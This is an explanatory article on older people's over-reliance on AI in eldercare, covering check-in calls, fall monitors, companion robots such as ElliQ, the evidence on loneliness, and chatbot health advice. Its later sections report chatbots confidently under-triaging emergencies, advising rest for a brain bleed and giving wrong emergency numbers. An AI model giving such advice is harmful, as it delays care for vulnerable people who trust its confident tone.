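# Over-reliance on AI in eldercare and health-adjacent services, and how to keep human help and non-AI fallbacks

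## Where AI now stands between older people and help

Over-reliance on AI in eldercare means that older people, care staff or the organisations that run the services depend on an AI system more than its reliability, or the help it can give, justifies. Eldercare here covers help with daily life, at home and in care homes. Health-adjacent services are other services people need to stay well, such as health advice, pensions, benefits and insurance. In both, software now often does the first part of a job that one person used to do from start to finish, such as asking about tablets, listening for a fall or answering the phone, and a person is usually meant to do the rest.

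### The systems in use

An AI companion is a chatbot, voice device or robot that people use mainly for conversation and company. The National Council on Aging's *Can AI Help Older Adults Age Well?*, a guide for families, describes Marvin, who is 83 and lives in a residence for older people in the Bronx. Three times a week he has a long talk about sport, music and his younger days with Meela, a program that generates its replies as they talk. Meela's developers programmed it to encourage residents to join the building's activities and spend time with each other. Other companions are tabletop devices, such as ElliQ, a lamp-shaped robot that starts conversations unprompted. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes one in the home of an 88-year-old widower.

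A check-in call is a scheduled automated call that asks how a person is and reports to staff or, in some versions, to the family. Gary Lovelace co-founded one such service, Checkwell Call, after trying to keep an eye on his 86-year-old mother in Atlanta, who has diabetes and lung disease and wanted to keep living alone. According to Black Enterprise's *'Checkwell Call' Is A Black-Owned Business That Uses AI* (2026), a synthetic voice called Ava calls at a set hour and asks about pain, mood, food, water, medication and safety in the house. The family then gets a text message and an email, and can look up the recording. Care agencies can call hundreds of clients this way in one morning. In South Korea, more than half of local governments already use a check-in service called CLOVA CareCall, according to its maker, the internet company NAVER.

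Home and care-home monitors grew out of telecare, the alarms and sensors that connect a person at home to a staffed monitoring centre. Older systems relied on the person pressing a button, while newer ones use software to decide whether something has happened. Kami Vision's Fall Detect Camera, one of the products in the National Council on Aging's *A New Era of Care* (2026), analyses video of a room and alerts relatives when it classifies a movement as a fall. Other monitors use pressure sensors in the bed or floor, or learn someone's usual pattern of movement and flag departures from it.

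An older person may never see the AI tool that helps write their records. Magic Notes, from the British company Beam, records a social worker's visit and turns the recording into a draft assessment, which the worker should then correct. Whoever visits next reads the draft as the record, so a mistake the first worker misses reaches people who were not at the visit.

Older people ask health questions of general assistants such as ChatGPT, and no nurse or relative learns of the question or the answer unless the older person mentions it. An automated voice agent now answers first when someone calls the US Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions, so callers do not choose to use it.

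*Technology & the Dynamics of Care for Older People* (Fetterolf, Elder and colleagues, 2025) sorts care technologies by whether their designers hope they will replace a human carer, mediate between a carer and the person cared for, or augment what the carer does. These categories are useful mostly because a product can drift from one to another. Lovelace says he built his call to spare his mother "drill-sergeant questions", so they could talk about nicer things. In a busier family, the same call could easily become the only one that day. Monitors do almost nothing but mediate, so their usefulness depends largely on the person who answers the alert.

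### Why they have spread

In 1960, fewer than 9% of people in the 38 mostly wealthy countries that now make up the OECD were 65 or older. By 2023 the share was 18.5%, or more than 252 million people, and the OECD expects it to reach 26.4% by 2050. Over the same period, it expects the share aged 80 and over, the group most likely to need daily help, to roughly double from 4.9% to 9.6%. In Korea, it expects that share to rise from 4.4% to 16.5%.

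The supply of paid carers has not kept up with need. The OECD counts five long-term care workers for every 100 people aged 65 and over, the same as in 2013, with a range from 13 in Norway to 0.2 in Greece. People over 80 were about a quarter of the over-65s in 2023 and will be more than a third by 2050, so the same ratio will mean less care for each person who needs it. The jobs are hard to fill because they combine low wages, heavy lifting, mental strain and little recognition. More than a third of the workers are part-time, and one in six has a fixed-term contract. In the United States, the median home health or personal care aide earned $16.12 an hour in 2023. *An Integrated Analysis of Factors Influencing Acceptance of Care Robots* (Yoon, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that Korea will need another 990,000 caregivers by 2043 to keep today's ratios, while the supply peaks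 at just over 800,000 in the mid-2030s and then shrinks.

Public services leave gaps in care that devices can fill cheaply. Of 25 countries in the OECD's *The Economic Benefit of Promoting Healthy Ageing and Community Care*, 40% limit how many hours of home care a person can receive, and only 30% of OECD countries provide help at home around the clock. The OECD points to the Nordic countries and Japan, where digital technology keeps monitoring costs down and frees staff for other work. Families provide much of the remaining care. About one person in eight aged 50 and over gives unpaid care, according to the OECD's *Ageing and long-term care*, and as families get smaller, fewer people will be available to do it.

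In the United States, the share of over-65s who live alone fell from 29% in 1990 to 26% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *A smaller share of older U.S. adults live alone today*. The number living alone still rose because the older population grew so much. Among people aged 85 and over, the share is 38%. The figures are higher in the EU, where 40.8% of women and 20.9% of men aged 65 and over were the only adult in their household in 2022, according to Eurostat's *Household composition statistics* (2024). The number of older men who were the only adult in their household had grown by 58.6% since 2009. Querin, Bernini and colleagues (2026), projecting household types for the European Commission, expect living alone to keep growing, most of all at older ages and among women.

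None of this makes AI inevitable, since governments could raise wages or pay for more hours of care, and some do. Fetterolf and colleagues add that technology companies' search for new markets also drives adoption, regardless of need, and that care is a large market where buyers are short of staff and families are worried.

### Over-reliance and the errors it leads to

Psychologists who studied pilots in automated cockpits developed much of the vocabulary for what can go wrong. The terms apply quite well to care, though findings about pilots may not.

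- *Over-reliance* is depending on a system more than its reliability, or the help it can actually give, justifies. A man who feels faint at nine in the evening decides to mention it in tomorrow's check-in call, whose report no member of staff will open before noon.
- *Automation complacency* is checking less, or less carefully, because one believes an automated system is watching. Night staff stop looking into the rooms that have bed sensors.
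- *Automation bias* is preferring a machine's output to other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. A daughter thinks her mother sounds breathless, reads "no concerns" in the call summary and lets it go.
- An *omission error* is a failure to act because the system gave no warning. A resident lies on the bathroom floor until breakfast because the sensor covered only the bed.
- A *commission error* is acting on a system's wrong advice. A carer gives a second dose of a blood-pressure drug because the dispenser's log wrongly lists the first as missed.

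Complacency and bias are habits that can last a long time before they lead to an error of omission or commission. In a hypothetical care home, fifty residents each fall four times a year and sensors catch 95% of the falls. Staff get an alarm for 190 of the 200 falls and no alarm for the other ten. If those ten are spread evenly among twenty carers, each will encounter one about every two years. A carer will conclude from her own experience that the sensors work, and on almost any given night she will be right. Only someone who counts falls across the whole home can see that the sensors miss ten a year.

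Reliance can also be too low. An alarm pendant can't help a woman who leaves it on the bathroom door because she thinks it makes her look frail, and a sensor can't alert staff who have muted it after a week of false alarms. Yoon and colleagues note that care robots often achieve less in real life than their developers expect because older people do not take to them. Telling everyone to trust the machine less is therefore poor advice. Reliance on a device should match how reliable it is at each task, since the same device can be good at reminding someone to take her lunchtime tablets but useless if she has a stroke.

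Families need a fair idea of how reliable an AI system is to decide how far to rely on it, and buyers mostly lack that information. The National Council on Aging looked at AI tools across the whole range of home-care work and found very few rigorous, independent evaluations. Kami Vision puts the accuracy of its fall-detection camera at 99.5%, but a family can't decide how often to phone from that figure alone. If a camera has to classify 2,000 movements a week and one of them is a fall, a camera that never raised an alarm would be 99.95% accurate and would miss the fall. Families need to know the share of real falls the camera misses and the number of false alarms in an ordinary week. They also need to know how long it takes for someone to arrive, which no test of the camera can measure.

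### Why later life raises the stakes

A forty-year-old who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can usually check it against other sources, ask a colleague, or notice that it makes no sense. People tend to lose these checks as they age, often several at a time.

The National Council on Aging warns that cognitive decline can make people more vulnerable to misinformation and scams, and more likely to rely on advice that no clinician or carer has confirmed. Cognitive impairment also makes consent less reliable. Fetterolf and colleagues give the example of a man they call Isaiah, who is eighty, has dementia and plays music on an Alexa speaker. His son, who lives far away, uses an app to track how often Isaiah talks to the speaker and takes frequent use as a good sign. Isaiah does not understand that his son can see this.

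Hearing loss makes any speech-based service harder to use, especially by phone, where the listener can't see the speaker's face. Someone who mishears a question may answer a different one, and "fine" is a very common answer to a question the person didn't catch. A human caller may hear the hesitation and ask again, but whether an automated caller does depends on its design.

People need digital skill and confidence to work around a bad system. The OECD reports that older people have lower digital health literacy than younger people, meaning they find it harder to use digital tools and online sources for their health. Many older home care clients also lack reliable internet access. Someone who does not know that she can interrupt the automated voice, or find the same form elsewhere, will accept whatever the system offers or hang up.

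Across OECD countries, 11% of older people go a year without seeing a friend in person, more than twice the share among people of all ages, according to the OECD's figures on social connection. If a check-in call misses a problem, a daily visitor can still notice it, but for someone without a daily visitor, the call may be the only chance to catch the problem before it gets worse.

Some emergencies also leave no time for a second attempt at getting help. More than 14 million older Americans, one in four, report a fall each year, and unintentional falls are the leading cause of death from injury after 65. Someone who cannot get up cannot go for help, and the harm grows with every hour they wait. After a stroke, doctors can generally give clot-dissolving drugs only within about four and a half hours, and brain tissue dies throughout the wait. A chatbot's suggestion to rest and see how things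 go would be harmless for most complaints but disastrous for a stroke.

### Where dependence forms

Older people, staff and organisations can each come to depend on AI, and a safeguard that works for one may do nothing for another.

Older people come to over-rely on AI out of habit and comfort, and often because they have nothing better. The device is available at night and responds patiently, and asking it bothers nobody. On-screen warnings do little to help, especially for people who won't remember them. It helps more to give older people a way to reach a person without going through the AI, and to have someone ask now and then what they use it for. The National Council on Aging recommends scheduling these conversations to find out whether the person is becoming too attached to the AI and whether the information it gives is accurate.

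Staff come to depend on a system because it works for long stretches and because they are short of time. The remedies here are changes in working practice: telling carers how often the sensor misses, keeping some checks that happen whether or not an alarm sounds, and giving the worker who signs a machine-written note time to read it. Relatives who receive the alerts are in much the same position as staff, but usually have less training and no colleague to ask. Isaiah's son, for example, has only weak evidence that his father has eaten if all he knows is that Isaiah asked for a song.

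An organisation can come to depend on AI through its budgets and rotas, even if nobody there trusts the machine. A care provider installs monitors and removes a night post, or an agency puts a voice agent on its phone line and lets the call-takers go. Each decision may be reasonable at the time, but the organisation would need months to recruit and train replacements, whereas a carer can decide tonight to walk the corridor more often. The organisation's choices also limit what everyone else can do. Teaching a carer to double-check the sensors is little use if she is alone on the floor with forty residents, and so is telling an older man to ask for a person if the line has none. Safeguards at this level have to be things like minimum staffing, contract terms with the supplier, and rehearsals with the system switched off. These are up to managers, funders and regulators, who seldom meet the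 older people affected.

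## Whether AI companions relieve loneliness

Agencies and families buy AI companions mainly to make older people less lonely, so how much it makes sense to rely on them depends first on whether they do that. The most often repeated figure, 95%, is for ElliQ, a lamp-shaped robot. It comes from user surveys with no comparison group, and many of the people who quote it have misread it. The few controlled trials are small and suggest a modest benefit at best. In one of the more encouraging trials, people wrote the robot's replies.

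### A day with a companion

Sandra Cota is 79 and lives in the Bronx, where for years the television filled the silence between phone calls. Now a robot called ElliQ detects when she comes into the room in the morning, greets her, and asks how she slept, how she feels and what she has planned. If she mentions that her back hurts, the robot brings it up again later. Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the New York programme that gave Cota her robot, lists its other features: quizzes, audiobooks, seated exercises, virtual outings, medication reminders and a log for weight or blood pressure.

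Georgeann Krell, who is 78 and lost her husband in 2025, has coffee with her AI companion and talks to it about his death. It sometimes asks whether she needs a hug and shows hearts on its screen. "You have to make sure you know she's a machine," Krell says in CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely*.

A smart speaker mostly waits for a command, whereas ElliQ starts conversations. According to Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, its software uses a camera and microphone to decide when to speak, and adjusts its suggestions based on the user's past responses. It prompts users several times a day, which surprised or annoyed some of them. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other research in which people found unprompted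 talk from a robot intrusive or patronising. Broadbent and colleagues think ElliQ best suits people who live alone and do not consider themselves socially active.

New York's Office for the Aging began giving away ElliQ companion robots in 2022. It has placed about 900 and has a waiting list of about 300. Staff choose recipients partly by how lonely they are, asking questions such as "How often do you feel that no one really knows you well?" They also question any carers the person has, and they turn down anyone with dementia, WAMC (2023) reported. Other states use different criteria. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* describes a widow with early-onset Alzheimer's disease who got her ElliQ through the Maryland Commission on Aging. Whatever their quality, New York's results are therefore weak evidence about how the robot affects people like her.

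Fortune (2023) reported that the New Yorkers averaged 33.6 interactions a day with the robots, and the average had reached 41 by 2026. This heavy use shows that people have not abandoned the robots, as they do many care devices. It is weak evidence of relief, though, since people may talk to a robot this often because they are still lonely.

### How researchers score loneliness

Loneliness is the distress people feel when their relationships fall short of the ones they want. An observer can't tell whether people are lonely from how often they see others, so researchers ask them.

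Studies usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The full version has 20 questions, each with four possible answers from "never" to "always", and totals run from 20 to 80, with higher scores meaning more loneliness. Murayama and Takase ran a trial around Tokyo (*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, 2025) with volunteers who all lived alone and felt lonely, and their average score at the start was about 40. A person who moves one step, say from "sometimes" to "rarely", on three of the 20 questions lowers their total by three points. A short version has three questions, about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. Its total often runs from 3 to 9, so a single point counts for much more.

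These scales are useful because nobody has to judge the treatment. Researchers compare scores from before and after. The survey behind the best-known ElliQ results instead used CoBot-I-7, a seven-question form on which people say whether they feel less lonely with the robot. Broadbent and colleagues explain that ElliQ itself presented the questions, after the user had lived with it for at least 30 days. Many earlier users had told the company they thought of ElliQ as a friend, so people may well have been generous when it asked whether it had helped them.

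### Where the 95% comes from

In August 2023 New York's Office for the Aging and Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, announced that their pilot had "reduced loneliness by 95%", in the words of Robotics 24/7. The Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of ‘empathetic’ robots in care of elderly* repeated the claim from the state's report, and CBS News was still reporting "a 95% reduction in loneliness and isolation" after Krell had received her robot. A literal 95% reduction would be astonishing. Someone who scored 50 on the UCLA loneliness scale, where the minimum is 20, would have to drop to 21.5.

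The 95% figure is the share of users who reported less loneliness, not the amount by which their loneliness fell. *The Results Are In* (Andruszkiewicz, 2023), a post on Intuition Robotics' site, reports that the company surveyed 278 users, of whom 173 completed the survey, and that 95.9% of those 173 reported less loneliness. A user who felt slightly less lonely counts the same as one who felt much less lonely. Greg Olsen, who runs New York's Office for the Aging, described the state's figure correctly to Fortune in September 2023, as 95% of users reporting a reduction, but the incorrect claim of a 95% reduction in loneliness spread more widely.

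About 166 of the 173 people who answered (95.9%) reported feeling less lonely, but another 105 did not answer. If none of those 105 felt less lonely, the share falls to roughly 60% (166 of 278). If all of them did, it rises to about 97%. The true share is probably well below 97%, because Broadbent and colleagues found that the people who answered had used their robots on more days than those who did not answer. The sample also left out anyone who gave up on the robot within a month.

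Broadbent and colleagues report a lower figure from what appears to be the same survey, with the same 278 people approached and 173 replies. Of those who replied, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they were less lonely in the robot's company. That is about 138 people, or half of everyone approached. The higher figure may include people who chose a weaker answer. On quality of life, at least, the share who felt better rose from 74% to 90% when the researchers included those who answered "somewhat better".

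Broadbent and colleagues trace New York's 95% to 107 older people who had lived with ElliQ for at least 30 days. Some of them were also among the 173, while others joined later, so the 95% does not independently confirm the figure from the 173. The 107 were a small part of a pilot that had supplied ElliQ to more than 800 people. ICAA's *ROBOPAL ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95 among NYC older adults* (2023) called the pilot's well-being data unpublished.

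A larger problem than the response rate is that nobody surveyed similar people without a robot. New York picks people partly because they are lonely at the time, and loneliness often eases within months without any help, as it may for a recent widow. Others will have started going to a lunch club, or heard more from a daughter who was pleased about the robot. A comparison group would let researchers subtract the changes that happen without a robot.

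Intuition Robotics' earlier survey, published in its *2022 ElliQ Impact Report*, did use the UCLA loneliness scale, but it covered only 40 users, all of whom chose to take part. *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024), a trade-press article on the larger survey, wrongly mentions "randomized controls"; the published paper describes no control group. In the same article, Elizabeth Broadbent, a health psychologist at the University of Auckland, says the company mainly ran the study and that the next step would be a randomised trial, "half with ElliQ and half with something else". Several of her co-authors, including the company's chief executive, worked for Intuition Robotics.

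Such a trial has taken place. Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness* is the registry entry for a study at Baycrest, a geriatric centre in Toronto, and a Jewish senior living group in San Francisco. Participants were 70 or older, lived alone and had little daily contact with technology. The researchers planned to give a randomly chosen half of them ElliQ for eight weeks, compare them with the other half, and then give the robot to that second group. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Study Protocol* (2019) names the company as the study's sponsor. The researchers aimed for 100 participants and enrolled 54. The registry lists the trial as completed, but the entry contains no results and a literature search found none. The trial may have found no effect, been too small to interpret, or never been written up. It is the one experiment that could have tested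 the 95% claim directly, and five years after its protocol Broadbent and colleagues were still calling for randomised trials.

Public funding for the ElliQ robot has moved faster than research on its benefits. By July 2026, Washington State had agreed to statewide reimbursement for the robot, according to Intuition Robotics (2026). In October, the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) was recruiting older people for a study of whether the robot helps them manage their health. Kang, Kim and Pelish looked at a local ageing office that gives the robots away, and noted in *Interaction with ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Companion Robot among Older People* that no systematic evaluation had assessed the robot's benefit.

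### A Tokyo trial with people behind the robot

Unlike the ElliQ surveys, Murayama and Takase's trial had a control group. It tested a different robot, a small humanoid called BOCCO emo. The researchers recruited people aged 65 and over who lived alone, felt lonely, and had no cognitive or physical impairment. The recruitment leaflets invited people to chat with a robot and did not stress loneliness. A computer randomly assigned 73 volunteers, 36 to have the robot at home for four weeks and 37 to go without until the study ended. The volunteers' average age was 82, and nearly all were women.

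Among the 68 who finished, loneliness fell from 41.2 to 37.4 on the 20-to-80 scale in the robot group and by 0.6 points in the control group. The difference between the changes was 3.1 points in the robot's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 5.9. A measure of psychological well-being also improved by 1.9 points out of 25.

Murayama and Takase chose the number of volunteers needed to detect a 7-point difference, which they considered meaningful based on an earlier trial of Paro, a robot seal. The difference they found was less than half that, and its confidence interval lies entirely below 7, with a lower end of 0.4, which is close to no effect. So the robot probably helped, by about as much as one step on three of the 20 questions. Murayama and Takase suggest that the difference was smaller than expected because Japanese people tend to play down negative feelings, and because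 people in their own homes have more varied social lives than the care-home residents in earlier trials. Either explanation could be right, but the robot's effect may also simply be small.

The trial tested regular human attention delivered through a tabletop robot, so the effect, whatever its size, is not evidence about AI. When a participant spoke to the robot, BOCCO emo, the message went to a trained operator, who wrote a reply for the robot to speak. Operators worked in shifts around the clock, and relatives could also send messages through the robot. Participants averaged five or six exchanges a day over the four weeks.

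Murayama and Takase nonetheless expect the result to carry over to automated robots, since people in studies of those robots describe similar experiences. This is weak evidence, because similar descriptions don't imply effects of similar size, and their own participants said that replies written by people made the conversations feel authentic. A third group with machine-written replies would have tested this directly, and a fourth that talked to the operators by telephone would have shown whether the robot added anything.

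Everyone in the trial also knew which group they were in, and the control group got nothing, so part of the improvement may come from having been chosen and visited. SECOM, a security company that supplied the operator service, paid for the study, and its staff handed out the questionnaires, though participants filled them in alone. Four weeks is too short to see whether the novelty wears off. The trial found no change in how often people met or phoned friends and relatives, but the estimate was too imprecise to show whether companions displace human contact. From a baseline of about 37 contacts a month, it is compatible with a loss or a gain of more than seven.

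### What pooled trials add

Pooling small trials can give a clearer result than any one of them alone, provided they test roughly the same thing. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, May 2026) pooled eight randomised trials with 611 participants. Because the trials used different questionnaires, the researchers converted each result into standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations usually counts as small and 0.8 as large.

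For depression, seven trials together showed an improvement of 0.25 (interval 0.02 to 0.48), which is small but probably real. This result provides little evidence about companions, because the two largest trials, with 142 and 135 people, tested computerised or robot-led cognitive training. When Gou and colleagues grouped the trials by purpose, those focused on mental exercises had more consistent results than those focused on companionship.

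Only three of the eight measured loneliness:

- A trial in the United States enrolled 50 people and gave one group a voice-based conversational system to use twice a day for 12 weeks.
- A trial in Taiwan enrolled 118 people, some of whom spent half an hour a week with a companion robot for six weeks. They met it in groups, so they had each other's company as well.
- A trial in the United Kingdom enrolled 33 people and tested a socially assistive robot on some of them for two weeks, in sessions of up to three hours.

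The pooled estimate for loneliness was an improvement of 0.67, but the interval runs from an improvement of 2.57 to a worsening of 1.23, or from an implausibly large benefit to serious harm. The interval is wide partly because the trials disagreed and partly because there were only three. With three trials, the method Gou and colleagues chose multiplies the standard error by about 4.3, compared with about 2 for a large collection. Using 2 would still leave an interval that includes zero. It is still unknown whether companions relieve loneliness, and this result does not show that they have no effect. Gou and colleagues rate the certainty of the loneliness evidence as low. The Tokyo trial is not among the eight they reviewed, and their rule that the agent had to use AI would have excluded it.

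Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, found a more favorable result using weaker evidence. They gathered 17 studies of older people without cognitive impairment. Too few had usable control groups, so they pooled the change within each group that received an agent. Across ten studies, loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52, and no study found an increase.

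A before-and-after study counts every change that happens while people use a machine as the machine's effect. In the Tokyo trial, that would have meant attributing the full 3.7-point fall to BOCCO emo, although scores also fell by 0.6 points among people without a robot. The error there is modest, but it would be larger among the recently bereaved, or in any scheme that picks people at their loneliest. None of the 17 studies kept the people scoring the outcomes from knowing who had used an agent, and half the groups had 18 members or fewer.

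Results from other robot studies are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression all improved more in the robot group. The review also covers a study of Hyodol, another social robot, in which loneliness fell in some groups of users, but by too little to rule out chance.

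All of this evidence lags behind current products. Only one of Satake and colleagues' 17 studies used a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. Intuition Robotics added generative AI to the third version of ElliQ, which it announced in January 2024, after the survey behind the 95.9% figure. Today's companions hold far better conversations than most of the machines in these trials, which could well make them better company but could also make them harder to stop using.

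### Less lonely users and dependent ones

The best recent evidence on ordinary chatbots is a survey from Guangzhou, in southern China, reported in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026). Chen, Yang and Chang surveyed 427 people aged 60 and over through six community health centres between March and May 2026. Of these, 168 had used a chatbot in the previous three months for company, to share their day or to seek reassurance. Most used Doubao, a general-purpose Chinese assistant. People who used AI only to look things up or write counted as non-users.

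On the three-question scale, which runs from 3 to 9, companionship users averaged 5.01 and non-users 5.87. The gap grew to about 1.2 points after Chen and colleagues adjusted for age, education, health, recent bereavement and the number of human ties. Users had fewer ties on average. The study measured ties on a 30-point scale of how many relatives and friends a person sees, confides in and can call on. The estimated gap between users and non-users was 1.6 points for people who scored 12 on that scale and 0.7 points for those who scored 20.

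The survey also asked users how much they depended on the AI, through four statements that they rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. In substance they were:

1. I rely on talking with AI to calm down when I am upset.
2. I feel unsettled when the app I usually talk to is unavailable.
3. I find it hard to stop or limit the conversations.
4. I find it hard to manage my emotions without them.

Each extra point on the average of the four dependence scores was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness. At that rate, a user who averaged very roughly 3.8 would be as lonely as the typical non-user, and users with higher averages would be lonelier. After accounting for dependence, how often people used the AI showed no clear link with loneliness. Two people may both talk to Doubao every evening, one for amusement and the other because she can't sleep otherwise, but only the second person's reason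 is much of a clue to how she is doing.

Chen and colleagues questioned each person once, so their survey cannot show whether companions help people with few friends or harm those who become dependent on them. Chatbots may make people less lonely, but the least lonely may also be the readiest to try one, and those who found it unsatisfying may have quit and joined the non-users. The users were also better educated and more confident with smartphones. Chen and colleagues adjusted for both, but they couldn't adjust for the most important factor, how lonely people had been before they started. The larger gap among people with few ties could also arise because well-connected people are already less lonely, which would leave less room on a short scale for a difference to show.

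It is also unclear whether dependence causes loneliness or results from it. Relying heavily on a chatbot might displace contact with people who could really help, or a lonely person may turn to it more and more for comfort. Both can happen to the same person, each making the other worse. Following people over time would show which change came first, and randomly assigning companions would show what the companions cause. Researchers in Guangzhou would also need a sample that represents the city, because this one consisted of people who happened to be at the centres and agreed to take part.

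An agency deciding what to do this year can still use the survey as a guide to what to ask. Chen and colleagues suggest that staff find out what an older person wants from these conversations, whether she has people to confide in, whether she finds it hard to stop, and whether the habit leaves time for the family and neighbours she wants to see. They warn against using the four statements to diagnose anyone, since no one has validated them. The second is still worth asking about, because every app goes down eventually, and a person who would be distressed by that needs someone else to talk to that day.

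## When older people act on an AI's health advice

Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening will sooner or later mention a dizzy spell or a swollen leg. The conversation can help her only if she describes the problem well enough, the chatbot works out what it might be and makes clear how soon she needs help, and she then goes and gets it. Chatbots are now good at recognising an illness from a full description. In the main experiment, which included adults of all ages, more went wrong in the exchange between person and chatbot. Evidence on older people in particular comes mostly from surveys and interviews.

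### Who asks, and how far they trust the answer

In June 2026, 17% of Americans aged 65 and over asked chatbots about health, compared with 32% of those aged 50 to 64 and 44% of those under 30 (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Pew Research Center, which ran that survey, had found 11% among the oldest group in February. The February survey asked a single question about medical advice, whereas the June one listed eight uses, such as making sense of lab results, so some of the rise may come from the wording. The detailed June results show that 29% of chatbot users of all ages use one to help decide whether to see a doctor (Pew Research Center, 2026).

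The University of Michigan's National Poll on Healthy Aging surveyed 2,883 people aged 50 to 97 in February 2025 and found that 14% had got health information from an AI they could speak or type to. A year later, AARP, the American organisation for people over 50, surveyed 1,031 people and found that 41% of those who already used AI had got health information from it.

In the National Poll on Healthy Aging, 46% of people over 50 had little or no trust in information from AI, and only 4% trusted it a lot. Half were not confident that they could spot a mistake in it, rising to 57% among people in fair or poor physical health, who presumably have the most questions. In an earlier poll about health misinformation from any source, low confidence was more common among people who rated their memory as fair or poor, according to Michigan Medicine's *Misinformation, AI & health*.

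Widespread distrust of AI does little to protect the people who do ask it for health advice, because they tend to trust it more. Of those who had used AI, 70% had at least some trust in its information, compared with 34% of those who had not. Wariness can also make the advice worse. In the AARP survey, 69% felt uncomfortable giving personal health information to an AI health tool. Their discomfort is reasonable on privacy grounds, but a chatbot with no record of a person's kidney disease can't account for it when answering a question about painkillers.

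### What gets lost in the conversation

The best evidence on how people use a chatbot's medical advice comes from a randomised experiment led from Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults through an online research platform. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

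When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high for people without a model. On their own, the models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people without a model, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

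In real conversations the models named a relevant condition about 69% of the time, down from 95%, largely because people had not told them enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the opening message was incomplete in 16 of them. In nine of those, the person never went on to mention another symptom. Doctors interview patients because patients don't know which details matter. An older person with four illnesses and a dozen tablets has more to leave out, and may put a new symptom down to an old complaint or to age.

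The models also made mistakes. When two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, a model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a participant in the UK part of an American phone number, followed by Australia's emergency number.

Participants then had to choose among the suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions people wrote down at the end, 39% were right, little better than if they had picked from the model's list at random. Some went by the model's tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Tone is a bad guide, since in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots underrated the urgency of a psychiatric emergency 23 times and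 reported high confidence every time.

The models in the Oxford-led experiment date from 2024. Newer ones have more medical knowledge, but that alone may not help their users much. Bean and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's score on medical exam questions and how well people did with it. When they replaced the human participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did far better than the real people had. Users' lack of medical knowledge can't fully explain why they do worse than the AI alone, since trained doctors working with an AI have also done so. A model that asks better questions and gives one clear instruction might well close much of this gap, but only a test with people can confirm it.

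Older people could do better than these participants because they have more experience of illness, and many would recognise symptoms that a 25-year-old wouldn't. But they could do worse, because the older members of an online panel are presumably more at ease with computers than most people their age. Participants were also calm and well, with the symptoms written out in front of them.

### How chatbots judge an emergency

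OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health version of its chatbot, in January 2026. That same month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well it sorts cases by urgency, known as triage, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and gender, whether a statement played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Advising slower care than a case needs is called under-triage.

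ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patients needed. The figure was widely repeated, and AARP told its readers that the tool had failed to recognise the seriousness of more than half the emergency scenarios tested. The 52% is 33 of 64 answers, all about just two patients: a 36-year-old with a worsening asthma attack and a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body runs short of insulin. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33. The researchers also tried four textbook emergencies (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart), and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Across the six emergencies the miss rate is 17%, and a different choice of cases would change it again.

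The stroke result is reassuring for older people, but the asthma result is less so, because serious illness in later life often lacks the textbook signs. An infection may first appear as confusion, or a heart attack as breathlessness without chest pain. A chatbot would have to judge these cases, like the asthma patient's, from how the symptoms are developing.

The way a patient talks about an illness can also change the advice. In borderline cases, where the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 answers with a statement playing down the symptoms, and in 8 of 240 without one. The clear-cut urgent cases showed no such effect. Someone who starts with "it's probably nothing" may therefore get a different answer when the decision is close. Giving the chatbot more information does not always help. In one scenario, about a person with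 suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, a message pointing to crisis help appeared in all 16 versions that gave only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 that added lab results and vital signs.

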